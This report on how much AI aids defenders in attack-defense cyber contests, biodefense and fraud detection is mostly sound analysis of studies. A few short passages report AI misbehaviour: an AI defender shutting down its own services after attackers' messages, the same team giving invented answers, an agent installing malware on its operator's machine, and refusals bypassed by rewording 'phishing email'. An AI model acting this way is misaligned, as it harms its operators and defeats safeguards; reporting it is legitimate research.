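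The agents also needed human help when they had trouble setting up remote control of machines they had entered, and the researchers steered them toward other methods. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the study, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. That is a reason to be careful with its recommendations, though the paper also reports the stricter definitions, which a vendor could have left out to make its defensive product look better.

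### How the rules shape the outcome

Match length matters a lot because a 15-minute limit cuts off long attacks that current models can complete. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, more than 60 times that limit. Extra time would also help defenders, who could test their repairs before installing them, so it isn't obvious which side a longer match would favor.

The scoring rules determine how much attack counts relative to defense. In one match, a team captured a 100-point flag but lost 100 points of availability, so it drew with an opponent that captured nothing and kept full availability. If the flag had been worth 200 points, the team would have won. Teams that made no changes to their own machines often kept full availability, which was enough for a draw if the opponent's attack failed.

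Hack The Box also doesn't publish the flaws in its machines, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because the defense was good or because the attacker missed the flaw. With a list of the flaws, they could count the share that defenders fixed before anyone exploited them, which would come much closer to measuring protection.

Ties make later matches hard to interpret too. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted alias1, Alias Robotics' own model, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines, and 40–50% of the machines ended in ties. *CAIBench* interprets this as a sign of comparable ability in attack and defense, but two teams that achieve little would also tie. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a follow-up that shares its main title with the study of 23 matches, tested software that advises agents on strategy. It found that advising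 only the attacker couldn't make up for an unadvised defender, though this may reflect scoring that rewards availability as much as it reflects hacking ability.

### Contests in 2026

Newer models have played in larger events, but mainly as defenders. The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition has student teams run a company's network while professional hackers attack it. At the April 2026 final, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 Claude agents that worked with little human help. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the Claude team finished seventh, ahead of four of the ten student teams.

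The attackers also used AI. While one of them was out buying lunch, his agent noticed a team's newly installed software, looked up its default password and broke in. Another attacker's agent installed malicious software on its operator's own computer. Because the contest ranked only defenders, it can't show which side gained more from AI.

In the regional round a month earlier, the AI team finished fifth of nine but kept fewer services running than most student teams, according to *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), a blog post by one of the attackers. It also answered a very large number of business requests from the organizers, but the judges rejected more than half of the answers as nonsensical, invented or incomplete. After the attackers sent a message hinting that some of the AI team's own files belonged to them, the team began shutting down its own services. A defender that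 accepts messages from outsiders gives attackers another way to attack it, and short matches between agents don't test that.

Anthropic reports that Claude placed sixth of nine at the same regional in 2025. Moving up one place in a year is weak evidence about progress, since the students were also using AI by 2026. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (qweary, 2026) explains that attackers at the regional could target every team, while organizers of the national final assigned two to four attackers to each team. A team's rank in the final therefore depended partly on who was attacking it. Several attackers were also hindered because their AI refused to work on a simulated industrial control system.

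NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia runs an even bigger exercise, Locked Shields, in which national teams defend simulated power grids, satellite links and military systems. The 2026 edition had 16 teams and more than 4,000 participants (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026). Pihelgas, who took part in the March rehearsal with a joint AI research team, describes using agents to sort and investigate alerts. Several agents found the same flaw on different machines at different times, so sharing their findings could have sped up the defense considerably. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* says that the company's agents ran semi-autonomous defenses at the exercise.

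Neither account gives a score for the AI or a comparison with a team that lacked it. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a representative of the NATO center called AI a "massive force multiplier" for both defense and offense. That is an informed opinion, but the exercise wasn't designed to measure the size of either effect.

*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how the center brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into Crossed Swords, its exercise for offensive operations, in November. NATO therefore has separate exercises for defenders and attackers. Running both roles with the same model on the same network would produce a much better comparison.

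The best-known attack-defense contest is the final at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes a field of 12 teams. The qualifying round for the final again used mostly puzzles in May 2026, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). An AI that solves puzzles well could therefore reach the final without showing that it can defend anything.

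### What contests leave out

In the 23 matches, automated checks stood in for users, so a repair that passed the checks but locked out some customers would not have been penalized. The collegiate contest does better because its business requests give defenders other work, but organizers can't reproduce thousands of employees who need to log in on Monday morning.

Old equipment is another difference between contests and real organizations. A contest team can repair a server at once, whereas a hospital may have a scanner that it can't update without the manufacturer's approval. Even with the modest hardware at the regional, the AI team had to skip a control panel, a camera and a thermal printer because it couldn't connect to them. Balassone and colleagues accept that real organizations patch slowly, and argue that equal conditions isolate the difficulty of each role. That is a good reason to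 use contests, but it also means that a tie in a contest doesn't imply a tie in a hospital. The researchers suggest adding obstacles such as staged patch approval to later tests.

Contest budgets are also artificial. In the 23 matches, the AI cost each team about $4 per match, and every team had the same model. A small charity and the criminals attacking it are unlikely to have equal budgets, staff or models.

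Finally, attackers in a contest are assigned their targets, while criminals can give up on a well-defended company and try another. Suppose each of ten organizations had the same 72% chance of keeping an intruder out as the teams in the 23 matches, and the outcomes were independent. An attacker who tried all ten would get into at least one about 96% of the time, even though each defender would win most of its matches.

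## How much does AI help defend against biological threats?

Nobody can hold an attack-defense contest with real diseases, so the evidence on biodefense comes from separate defensive tasks. AI has saved labor in sorting genetic data and designed proteins that work in the laboratory. Researchers haven't yet shown that it speeds up the response to an outbreak, and there seems to be no published trial comparing defenders who have AI with defenders who don't.

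Biodefense covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Health officials may not know at first which one they are facing, and much of the response is the same for all three.

| Step | What AI can do | What would show that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an unusual outbreak | Sort genetic sequences and health records | Days until a correct alarm, outbreaks missed, false alarms |
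| Identify the cause | Compare its genes with those of known organisms | Hours to a diagnosis, share of diagnoses that are right |
| Build a test | Suggest what the test should look for | Days until laboratories have a validated test |
| Design a vaccine or treatment | Propose proteins with the right shape | Share of designs that work in the laboratory |
| Test, make and distribute it | Help plan trials and production | Days until people are protected |

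### Noticing an outbreak

Harvard's Belfer Center points out that public health systems often spot a threat only after it has begun to spread. Outbreaks in 2025 exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). Sewage can give an earlier warning, because infected people shed traces of a virus whether or not they see a doctor.

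Laboratories look for those traces in two main ways. PCR copies one known stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so it finds only what the laboratory has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody expected, but it is less sensitive. *A metagenomic analysis coupled with oligotrophic enrichment approach for detecting specified microorganisms*, a study of groundwater, gives a detection limit of about 10 to 100 genome copies per reaction for standard PCR and about 1,000 to 10,000 copies per milliliter for untargeted sequencing. The units differ, so the exact size of the gap depends on how much of the original sample goes into each reaction.

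Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, express the sensitivity of sewage sequencing as the share of all sequences that would come from a virus if 1% of people had it. Suppose that share is one in ten million. A laboratory that reads a billion sequences would expect 100 from the virus when 1% of people are infected, 10 when 0.1% are, and one when 0.01% are. To get the same signal at a tenth of the infection level, it has to read ten times as many sequences. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data on 11 viruses with public health data to estimate both sensitivity and cost.

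AI can't find a virus in sequencing data if the sequencing machine never read any of the virus's sequences. McLaren (2026) explains in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend less on whose wastewater a laboratory samples than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. In early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequences in airplane wastewater than in city sewage. Choosing a better place to sample may therefore improve sensitivity more than using a better model.

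How easily a rise in an organism can be spotted also depends on its normal level. In *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance*, the common gut bacterium *E. coli* appeared in every sample and accounted for about 1% of the sequences per sample, while a rare fungus was almost undetectable. A small rise in the fungus would stand out much more than the same rise in *E. coli*.

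SecureBio (2026) reports the clearest practical results. Its sewage program picked up what it describes as a single measles case in an area with more than a million people, and had detected measles 21 times by March. This shows the method can be very sensitive, but not how often it is. To work that out, SecureBio acknowledges that it would also need to know how many of its areas had measles cases it missed. Its fastest detection took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying a local health partner. SecureBio sees a way to cut this to five days and, with heavy investment, three.

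AI helps by reviewing results that people used to check. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of sequences for review, but as the program grew, even that fraction risked overwhelming the reviewers. SecureBio now passes the flagged sequences to frontier AI models, which can search a database of known sequences and follow written criteria. The models handle the clear cases, which has reduced human review by about 80%. If review is the program's bottleneck, the same staff could now handle about five times as much data.

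As with Microsoft's phishing agent, the time saved comes from items that people no longer read, so a real threat among them could go unnoticed. SecureBio's update doesn't report how many genuine threats the models dismiss or their false-alarm rate. SecureBio could measure missed threats by mixing sequences from known outbreaks into the queue and counting how many the models discard.

False alarms matter a lot because dangerous new outbreaks are rare. Suppose a program tests sewage from 50 cities every week and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of samples. That makes 26 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new outbreak appears once every five years, officials would investigate about 130 false alarms for each real one, and they might start to ignore the system, as Coverity's customers did with its bug reports.

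Reading the sequence in detail can settle some of these cases. In November 2025, SecureBio found mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the virus probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler. A test that identified the virus only as mumps could have led officials to look for an outbreak.

### Identifying the cause and building a test

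Doctors can use sequencing on patients too. *Clinical metagenomics* describes a pilot study in which rapid sequencing of samples from people with lung infections gave same-day diagnoses in many cases, some of which led doctors to change the treatment. Sequencing patient samples is difficult because human genetic material often makes up more than 99% of the sample. *Evaluation of shotgun metagenomics as a diagnostic tool for infectious gastroenteritis* reports that sequencing detected every gut pathogen included in the study, but was less sensitive than PCR, cost more, and took more labor.

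The gain in these studies came from sequencing, and neither study tested language models. A model could help a hospital that lacks a specialist interpret the output, but researchers would have to compare staff with and without the model on the same samples to measure that benefit.

Once officials know the cause, PCR is better for testing large numbers of people. SecureBio considers it unmatched for quickly scaling up detection of a specific target, and is discussing how to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and having a validated test. AI can help choose what the test looks for more quickly. Laboratories still have to check the test on real samples and produce it in quantity, and there seems to be no public figure for how many days AI saves overall.

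### Designing vaccines and treatments

AI's best laboratory results are in designing molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, much as an antibody attaches to a virus. Across seven targets, its binders bound 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier design methods. EDEN, another family of models, designed short proteins meant to kill microbes, and 97% of them showed activity in experiments.

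A third model, ProteinDPO, proposed more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, and laboratory tests confirmed the improvement. Stability is useful in a vaccine because the natural protein easily changes shape, and the immune system should learn to recognize the shape the protein has before the virus enters a cell.

These results are far from a usable medicine. A protein that binds strongly in a dish may break down in the body, cause side effects or be hard to manufacture. A stable vaccine component still has to produce a protective immune response, first in animals and then in people. The 97% figure also isn't typical of AI design. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often don't work as intended and need real-world testing, though they still expect the tools to speed up research.

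A hit rate, the share of designs that work, is also a poor measure of how much time a model saves. A laboratory that wants five working candidates has to test about 100 designs if 5% of them work, but only five or six if 97% do. If testing 100 designs in parallel takes the same two weeks as testing six, the better model saves money and materials but little time.

Companies also choose which diseases to work on. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) notes that most investment in AI drug design comes from the pharmaceutical industry and startups, while little work covers the rare, fast-changing or engineered pathogens that matter most for biodefense. Good results on commercially attractive targets may not carry over to these pathogens.

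### Why a faster design may not mean a faster response

Designing a vaccine can take up a small part of the time needed to respond to a pandemic. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after the design was settled.

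Consider an invented outbreak with the following timeline:

1. The disease spreads unnoticed for 45 days.
2. Scientists identify the cause in 5 days.
3. They design a vaccine in 10 days.
4. They make trial doses and prepare the trials in 35 days.
5. The trials take 90 days.
6. Factories make enough doses in 75 days.
7. Health services distribute them in 40 days.

The whole response takes 300 days, of which 250 come after scientists have identified the cause. Different improvements shorten it by very different amounts:

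| Change | Total days | Days after identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 250 |
| AI designs the vaccine in 1 day | 291 | 241 |
| Sewage monitoring reveals the outbreak 20 days sooner | 280 | 250 |
| Factories start making doses when the trials begin | 225 | 175 |
| All three | 196 | 166 |

The largest time saving comes from making doses before the trials finish, which doesn't require AI. Somebody has to pay for doses that will be thrown away if the trials fail, as governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

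Detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier does more than save 20 days. If infections double every 10 days, officials find the outbreak at a quarter of the size, and they can start tracing and isolating cases long before a vaccine exists. The last column doesn't show this gain because it counts time the way the best-known international target does. That target, the 100 Days Mission, aims for a new vaccine within 100 days of scientists identifying a pathogen as a possible pandemic threat. Lucera (2026), in *From pandemic to preparedness*, confirms that the clock starts only after detection. Lucera is director of strategy at CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development and leads work toward the target.

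CEPI wants to use AI before an outbreak begins. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes vaccine components for H5N1 and several other families of viruses that scientists prepare in advance, so that they could adapt them to a new strain within days. This is a sensible use of a fast design tool. Moderna was able to design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. Advance design could also shorten the later steps if it produced a vaccine that worked at a smaller dose or didn't need freezing, neither of which a hit rate measures.

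AI might speed up trials and paperwork too. CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* outlines a planned system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, that would combine data from disease surveillance, vaccine design, clinical trials and regulatory submissions. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks AI tools could significantly shorten development. Neither organization has shown how many days this would save in a real response. However quickly a computer analyzes the results, people in a vaccine trial still need weeks to build up immunity.

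Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* quotes CEPI representative Mundel as saying that biosecurity is becoming "much more like cybersecurity". The comparison fairly describes the contest between attackers and defenders, but defenders have to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine, whereas a software maker can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost.

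### Trials of novices, and the missing trial of defenders

The largest public trial of AI in a biology laboratory tested novices because of concern that AI might help them misuse biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI models to about half of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The others could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on laboratory tasks that require skills useful for both medicine and misuse.

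Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), which is too few to tell whether AI affected completion. Participants with AI got somewhat further on average, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

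AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

The two results are consistent if hands-on skill is the main obstacle for beginners, which is how Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence. They also warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the tasks are so different. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and according to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, such studies understate what newer models can do.

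None of this measures how much AI helps defenders, most of whom are already trained. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but not new basic skills. If they are right, which is plausible, AI would help defenders more with analysis than with laboratory work.

One reason for the missing trial may be that people in the field often define uplift as help for attackers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines it as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm. The commission also wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments, but its definition of uplift excludes help for defenders.

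OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that evaluation "must cover both sides of the ledger". OpenAI gives vetted institutions access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and proposes testing AI in preparedness exercises with clear measures of whether readiness improves. It has reported no results so far. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding benefits, so independent researchers would ideally run the tests.

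A defensive trial would be easier to run in some ways than an offensive one. Bengio and colleagues explain that laws, treaties and the danger of publishing harmful information restrict studies of attackers, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks. Studies of defenders can use much more realistic tasks. For example, researchers could give 60 public health analysts the same simulated records, some from ordinary weeks and some containing an outbreak, and let a random half use AI. They would compare how many days each group took to raise a correct alarm and how many false alarms it raised.

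Funding for such work is growing. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments. The government is providing £100 million, and the companies are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Credits can pay for analysis and design, but not for the factories and trials that take up most of the timeline above.

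### Does offense have the advantage?

Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One reason to expect this, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026) in *Biosecurity Strategy*, is that the physical infrastructure of defense doesn't improve at the pace of computing, whereas AI laboratory assistance and design tools might. The invented timeline supports their point about defense, since physical work takes up most of its 300 days.

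Their point about offense is less certain, because attackers also have to do physical work, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed at it with or without AI. But a skilled group would find that work easier than novices did, and newer models may help more.

Some biological defenses work against many threats at once. *Can Wastewater Surveillance Enhance Genomic Tracking of Climate-Driven Pathogens?* notes that untargeted sequencing can detect both known and unknown pathogens in a single sample, so defenders don't have to guess what is coming. Cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses have the same advantage, whereas a software patch usually removes one flaw. Broad defenses also reduce ordinary disease, so they are worth having even if nobody ever attacks. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues for identifying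 technologies that favor defense, developing them first, and planning in advance how to get them to defenders.

SecureBio's reported successes, however, involve familiar diseases such as measles and mumps. An alarm also protects people only if officials act on it, and they may doubt a few unfamiliar sequences in sewage more readily than a ward full of patients. In the example above, where infections double every 10 days, officials who acted 20 days sooner would face an outbreak 75% smaller. If they spent 15 of those days confirming the alarm, it would be only about 30% smaller.

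## How much does AI help stop fraud, impersonation and synthetic media?

Banks in the UK alone recorded about eight successful frauds a minute in 2025, but the evidence on how much AI helps stop fraud is patchy. In tests, AI models catch most phishing emails but raise too many false alarms in chats and phone calls. Deepfake video detectors also often fail on new fakes in tests. Banks stop most of the money that criminals try to take without a customer's permission, though nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributes. There also seems to be no published field trial showing that AI warnings reduce the money people lose to scams.

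### How to count success

A fraud team can measure the share of scams it stops, the money customers lose per £100 of payments, or the number of honest customers it wrongly blocks. These measures can give different results. A bank that blocked 99 card frauds of £50 each and missed one investment scam of £50,000 would have stopped 99% of the frauds but prevented only 9% of the potential losses.

Fraud is rare, so banks have the same base-rate problem as security teams, and a detector that does well in the laboratory can be unusable. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, worth £1 billion, and 1,000 of them are frauds averaging £500. In laboratory tests, its detector caught 95% of frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments. The bank could set the detector to flag only the most suspicious payments.

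| Setting | Frauds stopped | Money lost per £100 of payments | Honest payments blocked each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 5p | 0 |
| Laboratory setting | 95% | 0.25p | About 100,000 |
| Only the most suspicious payments | 60% | 2p | About 1,000 |

If the bank used the laboratory setting, making a ten-minute phone call about each blocked payment would take about 2,100 full-time staff. The bank would probably choose the weaker setting instead, which would let 40% of the frauds through.

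### Scam and phishing messages

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used AI models both to write phishing emails and to catch them. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to get one of four kinds of phishing email:

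- 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email.
- 54% clicked when human experts had written the email.
- 54% clicked when an AI had researched the recipient online and written the email by itself.
- 56% clicked when a person had checked the AI's work.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the last three results can't be reliably told apart. AI mainly lowered the cost. A human took about 34 minutes to research and write a personalized email, while the AI did it for about four cents. A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by some of the same researchers, found AI-written emails less successful than those written with expert methods.

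The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter is usable, because a filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still get all 18 right about 5% of the time.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders. They estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful scam, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing, and that each successful scam earns $136. On those figures, each AI-written email earns about $1.72 on average and costs about 14 cents, including a minute of a low-paid worker's time.

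The researchers' calculation leaves out their own filter. If the filter blocked 97.25% of the emails, the average email would earn about 5 cents and the attacker would lose money. But that result assumes attackers don't adapt. They could easily run their drafts through the same model and send only those that pass. The researchers did something similar with their ordinary phishing email, which they rewrote until every email program they tested accepted it.

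Scams are harder to detect in conversations than in single emails. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports that language models often reliably spot scam texts that contain a link, such as fake delivery notices, but struggle with scams that develop through replies. Overall, the models raised too many false alarms for real use. Attackers' AI seems to be strong in long conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which a criminal builds an emotional bond before asking for money. In that study, 46% of participants did what an AI chat partner asked, compared with 18% for a human partner.

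Scam detectors can also flag harmless conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes testing a detector on 76 harmless chats that opened the way a scam might, such as with a message to a wrong number. It wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%. The researchers call this a realistic upper bound for real use, but with so few chats, the true rate for this kind of conversation could be as high as 14.5%. Most real chats look much less like scams, so the overall rate would probably be lower.

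Training a model on local scams can reduce false alarms but may make it miss more scams. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used records of 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. In the harmless cases, real police officers were calling people in for questioning. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now old, wrongly flagged about half of the harmless cases but missed almost no scams. Seven smaller models trained on the Korean records wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless cases, but missed about a quarter of the scams on average. The best of the seven wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless cases and missed about 2% of the scams.

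A phone warning must also come early enough. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that a model could make useful predictions before a call ended. But the researchers used scripted conversations with synthetic voices and didn't measure how long the model took to react once the fraud began. They advise against blocking calls automatically because false alarms would cut off legitimate calls.

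### Cloned voices and faked video

Researchers usually score deepfake detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

Deepfake detectors that scored very well on academic test sets did much worse on fakes that people had actually shared. For Deepfake-Eval-2024, researchers collected faked images, audio and video that circulated in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a competing detector, open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUROC on this collection, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

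The problem has persisted with newer video. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested detectors on these and 271 real clips. One detector's score fell from 94.3% on an older set of fakes to 49.8%, and another's fell from 92.3% to 63.1%. The best of nine detectors scored 69.7%. Unlike Deepfake-Eval-2024, this was a controlled test with no sound, so it did not measure how well detectors catch cloned voices.

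Human viewers also had trouble. In about 230 sessions, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% on two older sets. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, so their average accuracy across real and fake clips was about 64%, which is poor but better than guessing. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which is too pessimistic because people who couldn't tell real from fake would have flagged only about 24% of the fakes.

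Viewers identified only 25.2% of the most convincing generator's fakes when it started from a frame of real video, so they effectively couldn't tell them from real footage. Yet three of the automatic detectors scored 80% to 84% on the same clips, because they picked up traces that people can't see. The clips were silent and five seconds long, whereas someone who gets a video call from a supposed boss can ask questions or call back on a known number.

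Detectors get worse as generators change, sometimes within months. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one version of a dataset scored 99.7% on that version and 90.2% on the next. Retraining helps with some generators but not others. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on output from one of the new generators, its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, but its score on Kling 3.0 fell from 71.0% to 69.9%. Retraining it on output from a different generator lowered its average score.

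A bank may not need to know whether a voice is fake. If a cloned voice asks for an urgent transfer to a new account, the request itself is suspicious, and the bank can check the account and the amount however good the fake is.

### Payments and accounts

The most detailed national figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiles from its members' data. The report separates unauthorized fraud, in which a criminal uses a stolen card or breaks into an account, from authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending the money. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* breaks down the losses.

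| UK payment fraud | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized fraud that banks prevented | £1.68 billion | +11% |
| Unauthorized fraud losses | £703.4 million | −5% |
| Authorized push payment losses | £576.4 million | +19% |
| Total losses | £1.28 billion | +4% |

Banks stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without permission. Working back from the percentage changes, the figure for 2024 was about 67p, so the banks' defenses improved even as attempts grew by about 6%. UK Finance doesn't estimate how much of this came from AI as opposed to passcodes, staff training or police work. The 70p figure excludes authorized payments, where losses grew fastest. Criminals may have moved to tricking customers because breaking into accounts became harder, but the totals aren't enough to prove this.

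Company claims are weaker evidence. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, quotes National Australia Bank as saying that over six months customers abandoned more than A$195 million of payments after seeing a real-time alert. Some of those payments were probably legitimate, and some customers may have paid the scammer another way. The bank also counted more than A$48 million in scam payments that it stopped or recovered, which is a closer measure of prevented loss.

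The FBI's Operation Level Up, which finds and warns people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, had reached more than 8,000 victims and saved them over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $62,500 per victim, but the savings estimate depends on guessing how much more the victims would have paid. The operation is not known to depend on AI.

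### Warning people during a scam

Customers make the final decision in authorized fraud, so a detector helps only if they heed its warnings. The US Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* concludes that even warnings given in the moment often fail. People don't expect to be scammed, and scammers stir up emotions that make it hard to think clearly.

Kim and colleagues tested AI warnings on 98 people who listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. A third of them got no warning, a third got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw an AI's prediction of the caller's next move at every stage. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 with no warning, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the AI predictions.

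Most of the gain came from giving any warning at all, although the researchers present the AI predictions as the most effective method. By the last stage, the AI group's lead over the single-warning group had shrunk to 0.10 points. The AI group was more suspicious earlier in the call, before the single warning, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had told all participants that the call might be a scam, and nobody risked any money. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) reports that AI assistance also made people better at recognizing scams, especially fake job offers, but it too measured judgment rather than money lost.

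The strongest field evidence comes from a training game that doesn't use AI to detect anything. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 27,162 mobile-money users in Uganda. The trial tested an audio game, played on an ordinary phone, in which users practiced responding to scams. Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text-message reminders didn't help people who hadn't played. In Denmark, *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024) likewise found no significant effect from a large bank's mass message to customers over 40.

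An AI warning should therefore have to outperform a cheap training game as well as no warning. Li and Meng (2023) registered an experiment, *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, with about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform. It would have compared ordinary warnings, personalized warnings, an AI voice, a 15-minute delay and a block that users could lift after answering questions. It would have measured the right outcomes, namely completed payments, fraud complaints and money lost, but the trial registry lists no results.

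Google is testing a similar idea on Android phones. If someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, the phone shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds. Google says in *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* that its UK pilot helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It gives no comparison with similar users who didn't get the warning, so it's unclear how many would have hung up anyway.

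### Why national losses can't settle the balance

Total losses depend on how much criminals try to steal and what share of it defenders stop, and AI affects both. Suppose criminals try to steal £100 million and banks stop 70%, so customers lose £30 million. If AI then helps criminals try to steal £150 million and helps banks stop 80%, customers still lose £30 million, even though AI helped both sides a lot.

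Fraud totals also reflect many things besides AI. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figure may be too low. It probably is, because victims can report AI only if they noticed it, and the volunteers in DF26 missed almost half of the fakes. But a scammer who used AI might have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count wouldn't show how much AI added.

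Most tests ignore differences among victims. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the American losses, more than a third of the total, but DF26 relied mostly on students, and Heiding and colleagues recruited around universities. Microsoft's phishing trial used professional analysts, who are even less like a retired person talking to a fake bank official.

Attackers can also adopt a new tool without anyone's approval. Heiding and colleagues bypassed most models' refusals just by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". By contrast, a phone company that wants to use AI to listen for scams on calls needs its customers' consent, secure storage for the recordings, and tests in different languages and accents.

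Defenders have a big advantage of their own because banks and platforms see millions of transactions and can change their defenses centrally. A software maker has to wait for its customers to install a patch, but a bank can protect every account with a new rule overnight. It can also spot one criminal's account receiving money from many victims, which no single victim could see. UK Finance reports that sharing intelligence with a major platform improved its detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%, but doesn't say how many honest advertisers the platform wrongly flagged.

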